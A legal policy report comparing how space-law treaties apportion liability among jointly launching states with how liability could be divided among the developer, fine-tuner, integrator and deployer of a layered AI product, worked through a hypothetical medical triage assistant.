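# Dividing liability when several states or firms jointly launch a harmful system: space law and layered AI

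## What has to be divided, and between whom

Apportionment of liability determines who pays when more than one party is liable for the same loss. It has long mattered for building defects and polluted rivers. In the 1960s and 1970s, states wrote rules for rockets and satellites that they launch jointly. The same problem now arises for AI products, which often pass through several firms before anyone uses them.

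Dividing liability raises two separate questions. The first is what the injured party (the person, firm or state that suffered the loss) may claim from each participant (a state or firm whose part in launching or building the system may make it liable). The second is how the participants share the compensation among themselves. Ontario's Negligence Act answers both in a single sentence, quoted in the Law Commission of Ontario's report on the subject. Negligent parties are "jointly and severally liable" to the person who suffered the loss, "but as between themselves" each contributes according to its degree of fault, unless a contract between them provides otherwise. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics that drafts summaries of American law, covers the two questions under separate topics in its volume on apportionment and sets out five alternative rules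 on what the injured party may claim.

A drafter can change whom the injured party may collect from without changing how the participants share the cost. For example, a treaty could let the injured party collect full compensation from the richest participant, yet leave that participant with a tenth of the cost once it has recovered the rest from the others.

### The basic terms

Suppose two haulage firms each send an overloaded lorry onto a bridge at once. The bridge would have held either lorry alone, but it collapses under both, and the owner loses 10 million. The harm is indivisible because no evidence could tie one part of the loss to one lorry and the rest to the other. If the first lorry had only broken a railing and the second had only cracked a pier, each firm would pay for its own damage and nobody would need a rule for sharing the loss.

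Under joint and several liability, the owner may collect the whole 10 million from either firm, but never more than 10 million in total. Under several, or proportionate, liability, each firm owes only its own share. If a court finds the two equally to blame, the owner has to collect 5 million from each.

If both firms can pay, the owner of the bridge receives the same amount under either rule. The results differ when one firm is bankrupt. Its 5 million is then an uncollectible share, the part of the loss that falls to a participant who is insolvent, immune from suit or out of reach. Joint and several liability makes the other firm pay that sum, while several liability leaves the owner to bear it. In *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014), the New Zealand Law Commission treats who should bear the risk of an unpaid share as the key choice. The Commission took up the subject after a crisis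 over leaky homes led to many suits against several defendants at once. It found that people's views on which rule was fairer tended to depend on whether they expected to sue or be sued.

Other terms describe claims between the participants. A participant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. For example, the haulier who paid the full 10 million can sue the other for 5 million. EU law uses the term "recourse" for this, and the space treaty uses "claim for indemnification". An indemnity, by contrast, usually shifts the whole loss. If the second haulier had promised in a contract to cover any damage on the job, it would owe the first all 10 million. Such an indemnity agreement binds only the firms that made it, so the owner of the bridge could still claim the full amount from either haulier.

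Participants must be liable before liability can be divided between them, and the law has two main tests for that. Under a fault rule, a party pays only if it acted carelessly or meant harm, as when a driver runs a red light and causes a crash. Strict liability removes that condition, so a firm that stores explosives pays for the damage from a blast however carefully it stored them. The space treaty's "absolute liability" is a form of strict liability with very few defences.

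The meanings of "joint" and "several" vary between jurisdictions and sometimes contradict each other, according to a note in Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks. Anyone reading the cases should therefore check how each court uses the words.

### Where the space rules came from

The foundation is the January 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article VI, states are internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and must authorise and continually supervise the private ones. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) traces this to a Cold War compromise. The United States wanted private companies to have free use of space, the Soviet Union wanted to ban them, and the two agreed to allow companies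 as long as a state was answerable for each.

Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is liable for the harm the object does to other states and their people. The article does not explicitly require fault, but it also does not specify the basis of liability or which defences a state might raise.

A legal subcommittee was already working on a more detailed treaty, a task that lasted from 1963 to 1972, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space affairs. The resulting *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention, entered into force that September. Its preamble refers to "prompt payment" of "full and equitable" compensation to victims.

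The Convention sets two standards of liability, depending on where the damage occurs and what is damaged. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching State pays regardless of fault. For damage in space to another state's space object, it pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. Pedrazzi connects the stricter rule with the innocence of the victims. People on the ground have no part in the launch, and the Convention excludes those who do, such as foreigners who help to operate the object, along with the launching State's own nationals. Pedrazzi sees the whole scheme as resting on the idea of fairly spreading the damage from a dangerous activity that benefits humanity. Where several states launch together, an injured state may claim the whole loss from any of them.

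Under the Convention, states bring claims against other states. A farmer whose barn is hit by rocket debris cannot bring a claim herself, so her government has to present it through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the state responsible. She may sue in the launching state's own courts instead, but while that suit is pending, her government cannot use the Convention for the same damage. If the states have not settled after a year of negotiation, either may request a three-member Claims Commission. The commission's decision is binding only if the states have agreed to be bound; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. Pedrazzi regards this procedure as the Convention's main flaw.

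The Convention does not expressly mention private launches, which are now a large part of the industry. The prevailing view relies on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to treat a company's launch as a launch by its state. This usually makes no practical difference, because the state from whose territory the rocket was launched is liable anyway. The state's domestic law determines what it can then recover from the company.

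### Cosmos 954

McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* (2025) notes only one known case of a state claiming against another for damage from a space object. The object was Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that carried a nuclear reactor. It entered orbit in September 1977 and broke up as it came down over Canada on 24 January 1978. According to a Canadian government account, *COSMOS 954*, it scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometres.

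The Soviet ambassador assured Canadian officials that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. Canadian searchers nevertheless found fragments, all but two of which were radioactive, some lethally so. The search and clean-up, with American help, lasted until October and recovered about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's power source.

The statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) puts the cost to Canadian departments and agencies at just under C$14 million, but Canada asked for C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed only the extra costs of the operation, not what it would have spent anyway on the same people and equipment. It also left out the American costs.

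Canada's claim also faced a legal difficulty, because the Convention covers only injury to people and loss of or damage to property, and the debris had injured nobody and hit no building. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. No tribunal ruled on the argument. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, a little under half the claim, "in full and final settlement", without acknowledging liability. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted a formally non-binding principle that compensation for damage from nuclear-powered space objects includes the cost of search and clean-up.

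The Cosmos 954 case offers very little guidance on dividing liability. The Soviet Union was the only launching State, and Canada named it as such, so Canada never had to choose whom to pursue and the Soviet Union had nobody to ask for a contribution. No Claims Commission sat. Pedrazzi judged in 2008 that the Convention had "never really been tested", and Cosmos 954 did not test its rules on joint launches at all. Anyone who borrows those rules for another field has the text and some commentary to work from, but no decided case.

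### The four layers of an AI system

An AI product can likewise have several makers, though they tend to work one after another and some may never meet. Four roles matter for liability.

The base-model developer trains the general AI model that others build on. It chooses the training data and methods, decides what the model should refuse to do, and tests it before release. It also sets the terms of access, including whether customers may alter the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer often doesn't know how the model will eventually be used. A model that can draft contracts and explain homework may end up being used in a hospital, even if its developer didn't plan for that.

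The fine-tuner changes that model's behaviour by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples from one field. It controls those examples, the amount of extra training and the tests that follow. The extra training can make the model better at a specialised task, but it can also weaken some of the caution that the developer trained into it. A fine-tuner who tests only for the new skill may not notice.

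The integrator turns the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, connects the databases and other tools the model can use, and builds safeguards, such as a rule for when to hand a case to a human. It normally also decides what the product records about its own operation, which is important when someone has to prove what went wrong.

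The deployer is the organisation that uses the product on or for people. It picks the setting and the tasks, trains the staff, decides how closely they check the output, and can stop using the product. It usually sees the results first, but it may be unable to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

A firm can fill more than one of these roles, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model for its own wards. Legislators are already revising liability law to account for digital products. The EU's new product liability directive will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

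### The triage assistant

This report compares the rules by applying them to the same hypothetical case. Four separate firms, one for each layer, launch a medical triage assistant that sorts patients by urgency based on the symptoms they describe. In its first months, it tells a number of seriously ill people that they can wait. They get treatment too late, and the loss totals 100 million. The patients claim together, as one injured party, and allege a failing at every layer.

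| Participant | Its part in the assistant | What the patients allege |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Trained a general language model and licensed it to others | The model sounds certain even when a patient has left out something important |
| Fine-tuner | Trained the model further on past triage records | The records contained too few patients with unusual symptoms |
| Integrator | Wrote the instructions, the urgency scale and the rule for calling in a nurse | The rule called in a nurse too rarely |
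| Deployer | Used the assistant for all incoming patients at its clinics | Too few staff checked the rankings |

These are allegations, and how much each failing contributed to the harm still has to be proved. The harm is indivisible, meaning that no part of the 100 million can be attributed to one firm's failing alone. Three of the firms can pay whatever they are found to owe, but the fine-tuner is a small company that can pay only 4 million, including insurance.

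Let the fine-tuner's share be *x* million. If *x* is 4 or less, the patients can collect the full 100 million under either rule. If *x* is more than 4, *x* − 4 million of its share cannot be collected. Under several liability, the other three firms pay 100 − *x* million and the fine-tuner pays 4 million, so the patients receive 104 − *x* million. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full 100 million, and the other three firms cover the shortfall. Which of the three finally bears it depends on the rules between the participants.

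## Deciding who counts as a participant

Dividing liability starts with listing the parties from whom the injured party can claim. A party left off the list owes the injured party nothing, regardless of how liability is then shared. Where liability is strict, being careful is no defence, so whether a party is liable depends mostly on whether it counts as a participant. Under space law, liability for damage on the ground is strict, and the definition of a launching State is correspondingly broad.

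### Launching, procuring, territory and facility

Pedrazzi discusses the four ways a state can become a launching State. It can perform the launch itself, or it can procure the launch by getting someone else to do it, for example by paying another state to put its satellite into orbit. The state whose territory the rocket leaves from also counts, as does the state that owns or operates the launch facility, if that is a different state.

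Different states can fill the roles that make a state a launching State, as happens at Baikonur. The launch site is in Kazakhstan, but Russia leases and runs it. If Italy pays Russia to launch an Italian government satellite from there, Italy procures the launch, Russia performs it and operates the facility, and Kazakhstan supplies the territory. All three are launching States. Several states can also share one role, so there is no upper limit on the number of launching States.

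Each of the four criteria is enough on its own, and none requires the state to have had any influence over what went wrong, so Kazakhstan would be liable for damage caused by a fault in the Italian satellite's fuel tank. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* also treats a failed attempt as a launch and counts component parts and the launch vehicle as part of the space object. Italy could therefore have to pay for damage from a Russian rocket stage. However, a state that only manufactured the defective tank is not a launching State.

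International organisations can take on the same liability by declaring that they accept the Convention, provided most of their members are parties to both the Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. An injured state must claim from the organisation first. If the organisation has not paid within six months of the amount being decided, the injured state can claim from the members that are parties to the Convention.

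### Private customers and the New Zealand launches

The definition refers only to states, although companies now buy many launches. Suppose a Spanish broadcaster pays a foreign company to launch its satellite. Read literally, the definition does not count Spain as having procured the launch, because its government bought nothing. Spain may count, however, under the prevailing reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which treats a company's launch as its state's own. Pedrazzi describes this reading in connection with companies that launch, where it closes a gap because a company that launches from the high seas uses no state's territory. If the reading also covers companies that buy launches, Spain has procured the broadcaster's launch.

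Pedrazzi argues for a narrower reading of Article VI, under which a state could escape responsibility by proving that it supervised the company properly and that the company acted beyond the state's control. States have mostly not relied on this defence. Their national space laws generally require a licence for launches from their territory and for launches by their citizens and companies elsewhere. Pedrazzi thinks states may do this only out of prudence, but it still adds to the practice that supports the broad reading.

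Rocket Lab, a company headquartered in California, launches its Electron rocket from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. New Zealand is clearly a launching State because the launch takes place from its territory. The United States is also one if Rocket Lab's launch counts as a launch by the United States. Rocket Lab runs the launch site itself, so whether the United States also supplies the facility depends on whether the company's actions count as those of the United States. If the customer is Japanese, Japan might also be a launching State because it procured the launch.

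An injured state can avoid all these arguments by claiming the full amount from New Zealand. New Zealand would then face them when it sought contribution, because it has that right only against other participants. Its government therefore has good reason to settle who counts as a participant by agreement before the launch.

### Satellites sold in orbit

The status of launching State is permanent because each part of the definition describes something that happened at the launch. No article of the Convention lets a state transfer the status, give it up or wait for it to expire, and the participants cannot remove it by agreement.

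Suppose the Spanish broadcaster sells its working satellite to a Brazilian firm. Brazil had no part in the launch, so it does not become a launching State, even though the firm now steers the satellite. If Spain was a launching State before the sale, it remains one, and it is liable without fault if the satellite comes down on a village in a third country, although it can no longer control the satellite.

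A collision in orbit could leave the injured party worse off, because Spain would then be liable only for its own fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible. It is doubtful whether those persons include a Brazilian operator, so the owner of the wrecked satellite might have no claim against anyone under the Convention.

There is still a good reason to make the status permanent. If a sale could end it, a state's companies could sell their ageing satellites to a buyer in a country with no money to pay claims, and the people below would bear the risk. Permanence also makes the responsible states easier to find. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, the launching States must register the object, and the registering state keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Pedrazzi regards registration as a way to direct responsibility and liability towards a single state, although the other launching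 States remain liable.

### The battery pallet that hit a house in Florida

In March 2021, mission controllers in Houston used the International Space Station's robotic arm to release a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries. NASA expected it to burn up in the atmosphere. On 8 March 2024, a piece of metal from the pallet, weighing about 0.7 kilograms, went through the roof and upper floor of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida. Nobody was hurt, but Michigan Public's *A hunk of space junk crashed through his roof in Florida* (2024) reports that Otero's 19-year-old son was a couple of rooms away.

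Japan and the United States were both involved with the pallet. *The law as a last line of defence* (Napier and Doyle, 2025) reports that Japan had registered it, with its space agency as operator, and that a Japanese vehicle was supposed to remove it until delays ruled that out. The batteries came from a NASA-led upgrade of the station, and NASA identified the fragment as part of its own equipment for mounting them.

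Napier and Doyle start from the register and conclude that Japan would be liable. But the family's lawyer, Worthy (2025), in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*, considers the United States the launching State beyond question, because the equipment was NASA's and the United States had jurisdiction and control over it. Control is not part of the definition, however. A better argument would be that the United States procured the launch, if it arranged for Japan to carry its equipment up. Both states could then be launching States, since the definition allows more than one.

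The answer mattered to the family because the Convention excludes a launching State's own nationals. The United States would also have had to bring the family's claim against itself, which Foot Anstey's *NASA sued for space debris in potentially precedent setting case* calls "hopelessly circular". A family in another country with the same hole in its roof could have asked its government to claim compensation from the United States without proving fault.

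A claim against Japan was less clearly barred, because the exclusion covers nationals of "that launching State" and the Oteros were not claiming as nationals of Japan. Napier and Doyle suggest that the United States could have approached Japan through diplomatic channels. They add that Japan might have replied that NASA's predictions were grossly negligent, a defence the Convention allows against a claimant state.

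The family instead submitted three claims to NASA on 22 May 2024, totalling about $84,500, for losses that the home insurance did not cover. It mainly argued that Americans deserved the same strict liability protection as foreigners. NASA initially said the family could claim only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence and similar wrongs but not for strict liability. The family therefore argued negligence as well, pointing out that NASA's inspector general had criticised the agency's debris models about six weeks before the release.

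NASA offered a settlement that November. It paid the family and its insurer a total of $44,151.22, which Worthy describes as the first payment on a space debris claim in American history. No court decided whether the government had been negligent or which states had launched the pallet.

Worthy notes that the United States could argue for contribution from Japan or others if it regarded the operation as a joint effort. The Convention may not support this claim. It gives a right of contribution to a state that has paid compensation for damage, but it does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals, so a payment to an American family under American law may not qualify.

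### Four tests for an AI system

An AI system has no single launch with a set list of roles, so a legislator has to choose a test for who counts as a participant. The table applies four possible tests to the triage assistant.

| Test | A firm is a participant if | Result for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role | It holds a role that the statute lists | All four firms, provided the list includes fine-tuners |
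| Substantial modification | It changed the model or product beyond a set threshold | The fine-tuner and integrator, or neither, depending on the threshold |
| Control over the risk | It could have reduced the risk that led to the harm | Probably all four, but the court must hear evidence on each |
| Intended use | The harm arose from a use that it intended or permitted | The base-model developer drops out if its licence forbids medical use |

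Defining participants by formal role is closest to the space rule. Firms know in advance whether they hold a listed role, which helps them buy insurance and write contracts, and the injured party can identify them from public records. But a firm's role may have little to do with its influence. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses almost the same four roles as the triage example but justifies each role's duties by its control, foresight, benefit and capability.

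Testing for control directly is closer to the reason for imposing liability, but the results are less predictable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that the original developer and the fine-tuner each have only part of the control. A fine-tuner may know little about how the base model was built and have access to it only through the developer's interface. The developer cannot foresee every change that customers will make.

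An intended-use test protects a developer when someone uses its model for a purpose the developer never offered it for. Colorado's AI law limits developers' exposure in a similar way. However, developers could use disclaimers to avoid being counted as participants. A base-model developer that forbids medical use in its licence but knowingly sells to hospitals should still count. A statute can deal with this by including uses the developer could reasonably foresee as well as those it names.

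### How a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines formal roles and sets rules for when a party moves from one role to another. It imposes safety and documentation duties and does not determine who pays compensation, but legislators and courts may well borrow its categories. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a party that substantially modifies a product can already count as its manufacturer.

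The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name or trademark on the system. Under the article as adopted in 2024, a third party also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a clinic that turned a general chatbot into a triage assistant could become a provider without altering the underlying model.

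Under the 2024 text, the original provider also stops counting as the provider of that system, although it generally has to cooperate with the new one. A launching State cannot lose its status this way. The space rule is safer for compensation here, because a new brand name is a poor reason to block an injured party's claim against the original firm if that firm's mistake remains in the product.

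The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate threshold for changes to a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Whoever modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, and a modifier that exceeds it need only document its own changes. The guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act, and each case still needs its own assessment.

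Suppose training the base model behind the triage assistant took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The fine-tuner becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that, or 10²⁴. A fine-tuner that used 1 per cent of the original amount would need more than thirty times as much computation to reach the threshold. Where a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. If the developer of an ordinary model of this size kept the figure secret and the fine-tuner could not estimate it, the fine-tuner's threshold would be about thirty times lower.

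The amount of computation is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Most of the low-cost enhancements studied, which included fine-tuning, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Other studies they cite found that developers' safety training could be undone cheaply, and that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakened it by accident. The triage fine-tuner could make the model less likely to flag a dangerous symptom while staying far below the threshold.

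The Commission chose a high threshold to spare firms that build on existing models. That makes sense for paperwork, but using the same threshold to decide who may have to compensate patients would leave out almost every fine-tuner. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the AI Act's 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, gave organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk duties but did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

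### Components, raw materials and fine-tuning

Courts faced a similar problem long before AI, when someone made a dangerous product out of a harmless component. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result.

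American cases from the 1990s illustrate the rule. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had sold the Teflon in them. Courts generally rejected these claims because Teflon was safe in many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. The decisions protected a supplier with little control over the product, but they left injured patients with a bankrupt defendant.

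*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, applies this body of law to AI. It proposes that courts consider each firm's expertise, the stage of the system's life at which a safety measure would have been most efficient, and the context in which the system was used. It also proposes that they consider whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how far the supplier participated in the outcome.

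On these factors, the triage assistant's base-model developer could count as either a participant or a mere supplier. It resembles a supplier of raw material if it only licensed a general model, but it took part in the integration if its engineers helped to design the urgency scale. The patients could also argue that the model was defective because it sounded certain when information was missing. That behaviour would be dangerous in many products, so the developer would find it harder to blame the integrator's choice of use. Unlike Teflon, a model also supplies much of the finished product's behaviour, so the comparison with raw material is weaker when later firms change the model less.

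Fine-tuning fits less easily into the old categories. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats it as an ordinary act of use, when it "reconfigures" what a model can do and how it behaves. Zhang would base fine-tuners' liability on their ability to control the change and would require them to take care throughout the process. They would be responsible for new abilities they should have foreseen, whether or not they did, and would have to disclose risks and keep records.

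Zhang identifies several ways fine-tuning creates risk. New training data can compound a bias already in the model, an ability developed for one task can carry over into others, and the tuned model may be poorly suited to the setting where it is deployed. In the triage case, the base model's overconfidence and the shortage of unusual patients in the fine-tuner's records could reinforce each other. Treating the fine-tuner as a mere user would overlook its contribution.

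The argument is a convincing reason to count fine-tuners as participants, but it does not show that they should all pay. A fine-tuner that chose its data carefully and ran sensible tests may still have weakened a safeguard it could not see, and proving what its changes did is a separate task.

### Nets that are too wide or too narrow

A definition that covered everyone who adapts a model would bring in a very large number of firms. Williams and colleagues define modification broadly, including changes to the software around a model as well as to its weights. They report that the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modification, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Many of these firms could not have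 prevented a failure deep inside the model. Under joint and several liability, such a firm, if liable at all, might still face a claim for the whole loss.

One proposal sets two conditions for regulating a downstream developer. The developer must have made, or be likely enough to have made, changes that raise risk to an unacceptable level, and imposing duties on it must meaningfully reduce that risk. These conditions are meant for regulation, which applies before any harm occurs. A liability statute could adapt them by counting a firm as a participant if it made a choice that could have increased the risk of the harm and had a practical way to reduce that risk.

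The harm from an overly narrow definition is harder to see. Suppose a statute listed only the base-model developer and the deployer of the triage assistant as participants. The integrator, whose rule called in a nurse too rarely, might have prevented most of the delays by changing one setting. Yet it would owe the patients nothing under the statute, and the two listed firms might have no right of contribution against it.

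How broadly to define "participant" depends partly on the standard of liability. Under a fault rule, a careful firm that is wrongly included has to pay legal fees, but the court can dismiss the claim. Under strict liability, the firm may have to pay damages despite its care. A legislator who wants strict liability should therefore limit participants to a short list of roles with real control, while a fault rule can safely cover firms at every layer.

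### Open weights, data suppliers and cloud hosts

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download, run and change the model. European Commission guidance exempts such developers from some documentation duties if the licence is free and open, the model's details are public and the model poses no systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Teichmann, their duties are lighter because they can no longer supervise how the weights are used once these are public, so the burden shifts to those who adapt and deploy the model.

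The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it after release, but before release it had full control over the training, the testing and the decision to publish, and it knew that it could not take the weights back. A state that launches a satellite is in much the same position, and space law holds it liable even after it has lost control. Open-weight developers should therefore count as participants for flaws present at release and for changes that they should have foreseen, but not for every later modification by a stranger. Under this rule, the developer of a small research model would face little risk of liability, while a developer that ignored its own evidence of danger could not use the open licence as a defence.

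Data suppliers can be participants on the same basis as component suppliers. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* gives pre-labelled data as an example of a key component, and Zhang proposes a separate liability regime for data. If a company sold records to the triage fine-tuner and those records wrongly marked urgent cases as routine, the company's product was defective. If the records were accurate and the company disclosed that they included few patients with unusual symptoms, the fine-tuner was responsible for choosing to rely on them.

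A cloud host, which rents out the computers on which others train or run models, should not count as a participant for ordinary hosting. Copying the space definition literally would make it liable for every system on its machines, because it resembles a state that supplies a launch facility. But a launch site is used for one dangerous event at a time, which the state can inspect or forbid, whereas a cloud host runs software for very large numbers of customers and usually has no reason to examine their models. The host should count as a participant if it fine-tunes the model for the customer or supplies the filter meant to catch dangerous answers, because it is then doing the work of a fine-tuner or an integrator.

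## Choosing what the injured party may claim from each participant

A drafter can choose among four main rules for how much the injured party may claim from each participant. Joint and several liability lets the injured party collect the whole loss from any participant, while several liability limits each participant's liability to its own share. Under a threshold rule, participants whose share of the fault reaches a set level are liable for the whole loss, and the others are liable only for their own shares. Channelling directs every claim to one designated participant, regardless of who was at fault.

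### The four rules applied to the triage assistant

Suppose a court assigns 24 million of the 100 million loss to the fine-tuner, 36 million to the integrator, and 20 million each to the base-model developer and the deployer. The fine-tuner can pay only 4 million, so 20 million of its share is uncollectible.

| Rule | Most the patients can collect | Who covers the missing 20 million at first |
|---|---|---|
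| Joint and several liability | 100 million | Whichever of the other three firms the patients pursue |
| Several liability | 80 million | The patients |
| Joint liability for firms at least 50 per cent at fault | 80 million | The patients, because no firm reaches 50 per cent |
| Channelling to the integrator, without a cap | 100 million | The integrator |

The case for joint and several liability is strongest when the harm is indivisible. If each firm's failing was a cause of the whole loss, it is fair for each to owe the whole. The patients also had no say in the choice of fine-tuner, whereas the other firms could have checked its finances or asked for proof of insurance before working with it. Joint and several liability lets the patients sue one firm and leaves the four firms, which hold the records, to argue over percentages.

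The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a firm with a tiny share of the fault can end up paying nearly all the damages. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (Florida Supreme Court, 1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her car on a theme park ride. The jury put 85 per cent of the fault on him, 14 per cent on her and 1 per cent on Disney, but Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule for most negligence claims. In an AI case, the firm in Disney's position would often be the base-model developer, which tends to have the most money and may have had the least to do with the particular use.

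Several liability limits what each firm owes to its share of the fault, so a small firm can join a project without guaranteeing everyone else's debts. But the patients then have to pursue all four firms, and each firm has a reason to blame whichever one is absent from court. If the court assigns 30 per cent of the fault to an anonymous developer of open weights, the patients lose 30 million.

Several American states use a threshold to protect defendants like Disney. New Jersey makes a defendant liable for the whole loss if it bears at least 60 per cent of the fault, and Texas if it bears more than 50 per cent. These thresholds work tolerably well for a car crash with two drivers but badly for a product with many makers, because fault divided equally among *n* firms gives each a share of 1/*n*. With four firms, any threshold above 25 per cent can leave nobody liable for the whole loss, so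 each firm owes only its own share, as it would under several liability.

A lower threshold can make a small difference in a firm's assigned share expensive. If the threshold were 35 per cent, the integrator in the triage case would be liable for the whole loss. Even if the other firms paid all they could, it would pay 56 million, made up of its own 36 million and the missing 20 million. A finding of 34 per cent would reduce that to 34 million. The parties would therefore spend heavily on experts to argue over a difference of two percentage points that nobody can measure.

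California divides the loss by type instead. Since 1986, defendants there have been jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. This protects the injured party's basic needs without requiring a finding that one defendant was mostly to blame.

### Damage on the ground and in space

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* uses joint and several liability for joint launches, but the standard of liability depends on where the damage happens.

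Article II makes liability strict for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the injured state needs to show only that the space object caused the damage. Article XII sets compensation at the amount that would restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage, and no article caps that amount. A launching State can reduce its liability by proving that the claimant state, or someone it represents, was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. The launching State loses that defence if its own activities broke international law.

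The injured state has a harder task when the damage occurs in space, because Article III requires fault and the Convention does not define it. The state would probably have to argue that the other operator departed from good practice, for example by ignoring a collision warning when it had the fuel to move.

### Two colliding objects and a third state

Article IV covers harm to a third state. Suppose state A's dead satellite hits state B's working one, and the wreckage falls on a town in state C. A and B are jointly and severally liable to C without proof of fault. C can collect everything from B, even if B's satellite was in its proper orbit and could not have moved out of the way. B must then seek contribution from A.

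If the wreckage instead destroys C's satellite in orbit, the liability of A and B depends on "the fault of either" of them. Read literally, this phrase makes both states liable to C even if only A was at fault. That is harsh on B, because under Article III B would not have been liable if its own satellite had hit C's without any fault on B's part. The drafters may have meant only that each state is liable for its own fault, and no tribunal has decided which reading is correct.

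In February 2009, Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian military satellite, struck Iridium 33, a working satellite owned by an American company. A Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. If a fragment had hit a house in another country, that country could have claimed the whole loss from Russia, which was a launching State of both objects. It could also have claimed against Kazakhstan and, on the prevailing view of private launches, the United States.

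### Joint launches and agreements between launchers

Article V makes states that jointly launch an object jointly and severally liable for "any damage caused". Nothing in the article lets a launching State ask the injured state to pursue a more blameworthy partner first.

Article V does not specify whether its rule overrides the need for fault in space. Suppose Italian controllers carelessly steer the Italian satellite that Russia launches from Baikonur into a Japanese satellite. Italy is liable under Article III, which makes a launching State liable "only if" it or its people were at fault. Kazakhstan did nothing wrong, but Article V applies to any damage. The better reading is probably that Article V extends liability that already exists under Article II or III to the other launching States, so Italy's fault makes them liable too. Otherwise joint liability would add little in orbit, since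 the injured state would have to prove fault against each launching State. Kazakhstan could reasonably object that the drafters would have written such a large exception into Article III more clearly. A new treaty should include a sentence specifying whether one launching State's fault makes the others liable.

The participants may agree how to share the cost, but under Article V their agreement cannot affect the injured state's right to claim the entire compensation from any of them. Suppose Italy, Russia and Kazakhstan sign a contract under which Kazakhstan pays nothing. If a rocket stage falls on a village in Mongolia, Mongolia can still demand the full amount from Kazakhstan, which would then have to recover the money under the contract.

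General treaty law leads to the same result, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The express rule is still useful because it stops the launchers from arguing that the injured state knew about their published agreement and should respect it. The launchers can promise an injured state more than the Convention requires, because Article XXIII allows agreements that reaffirm, supplement or extend the Convention. A joint compensation fund would qualify.

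### Channelling in the oil and nuclear conventions

The *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1969) instead directs claims for tanker spills to the ship's registered owner, who is liable without proof of fault. The owner avoids liability only in a few cases, such as war, an exceptional natural disaster, sabotage by a third party, or a government's failure to maintain navigational lights. Nobody may sue the owner's employees or agents for the damage.

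In return, the 1969 text limited the owner's liability for one incident to 2,000 gold francs per ton of the ship's tonnage, with a ceiling of 210 million francs, unless the spill resulted from the owner's own fault. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must hold insurance or another guarantee up to the limit, and victims may sue the insurer directly. If several ships spill oil and nobody can reasonably separate the damage, their owners are jointly and severally liable, so even a channelling treaty needs a rule for several defendants.

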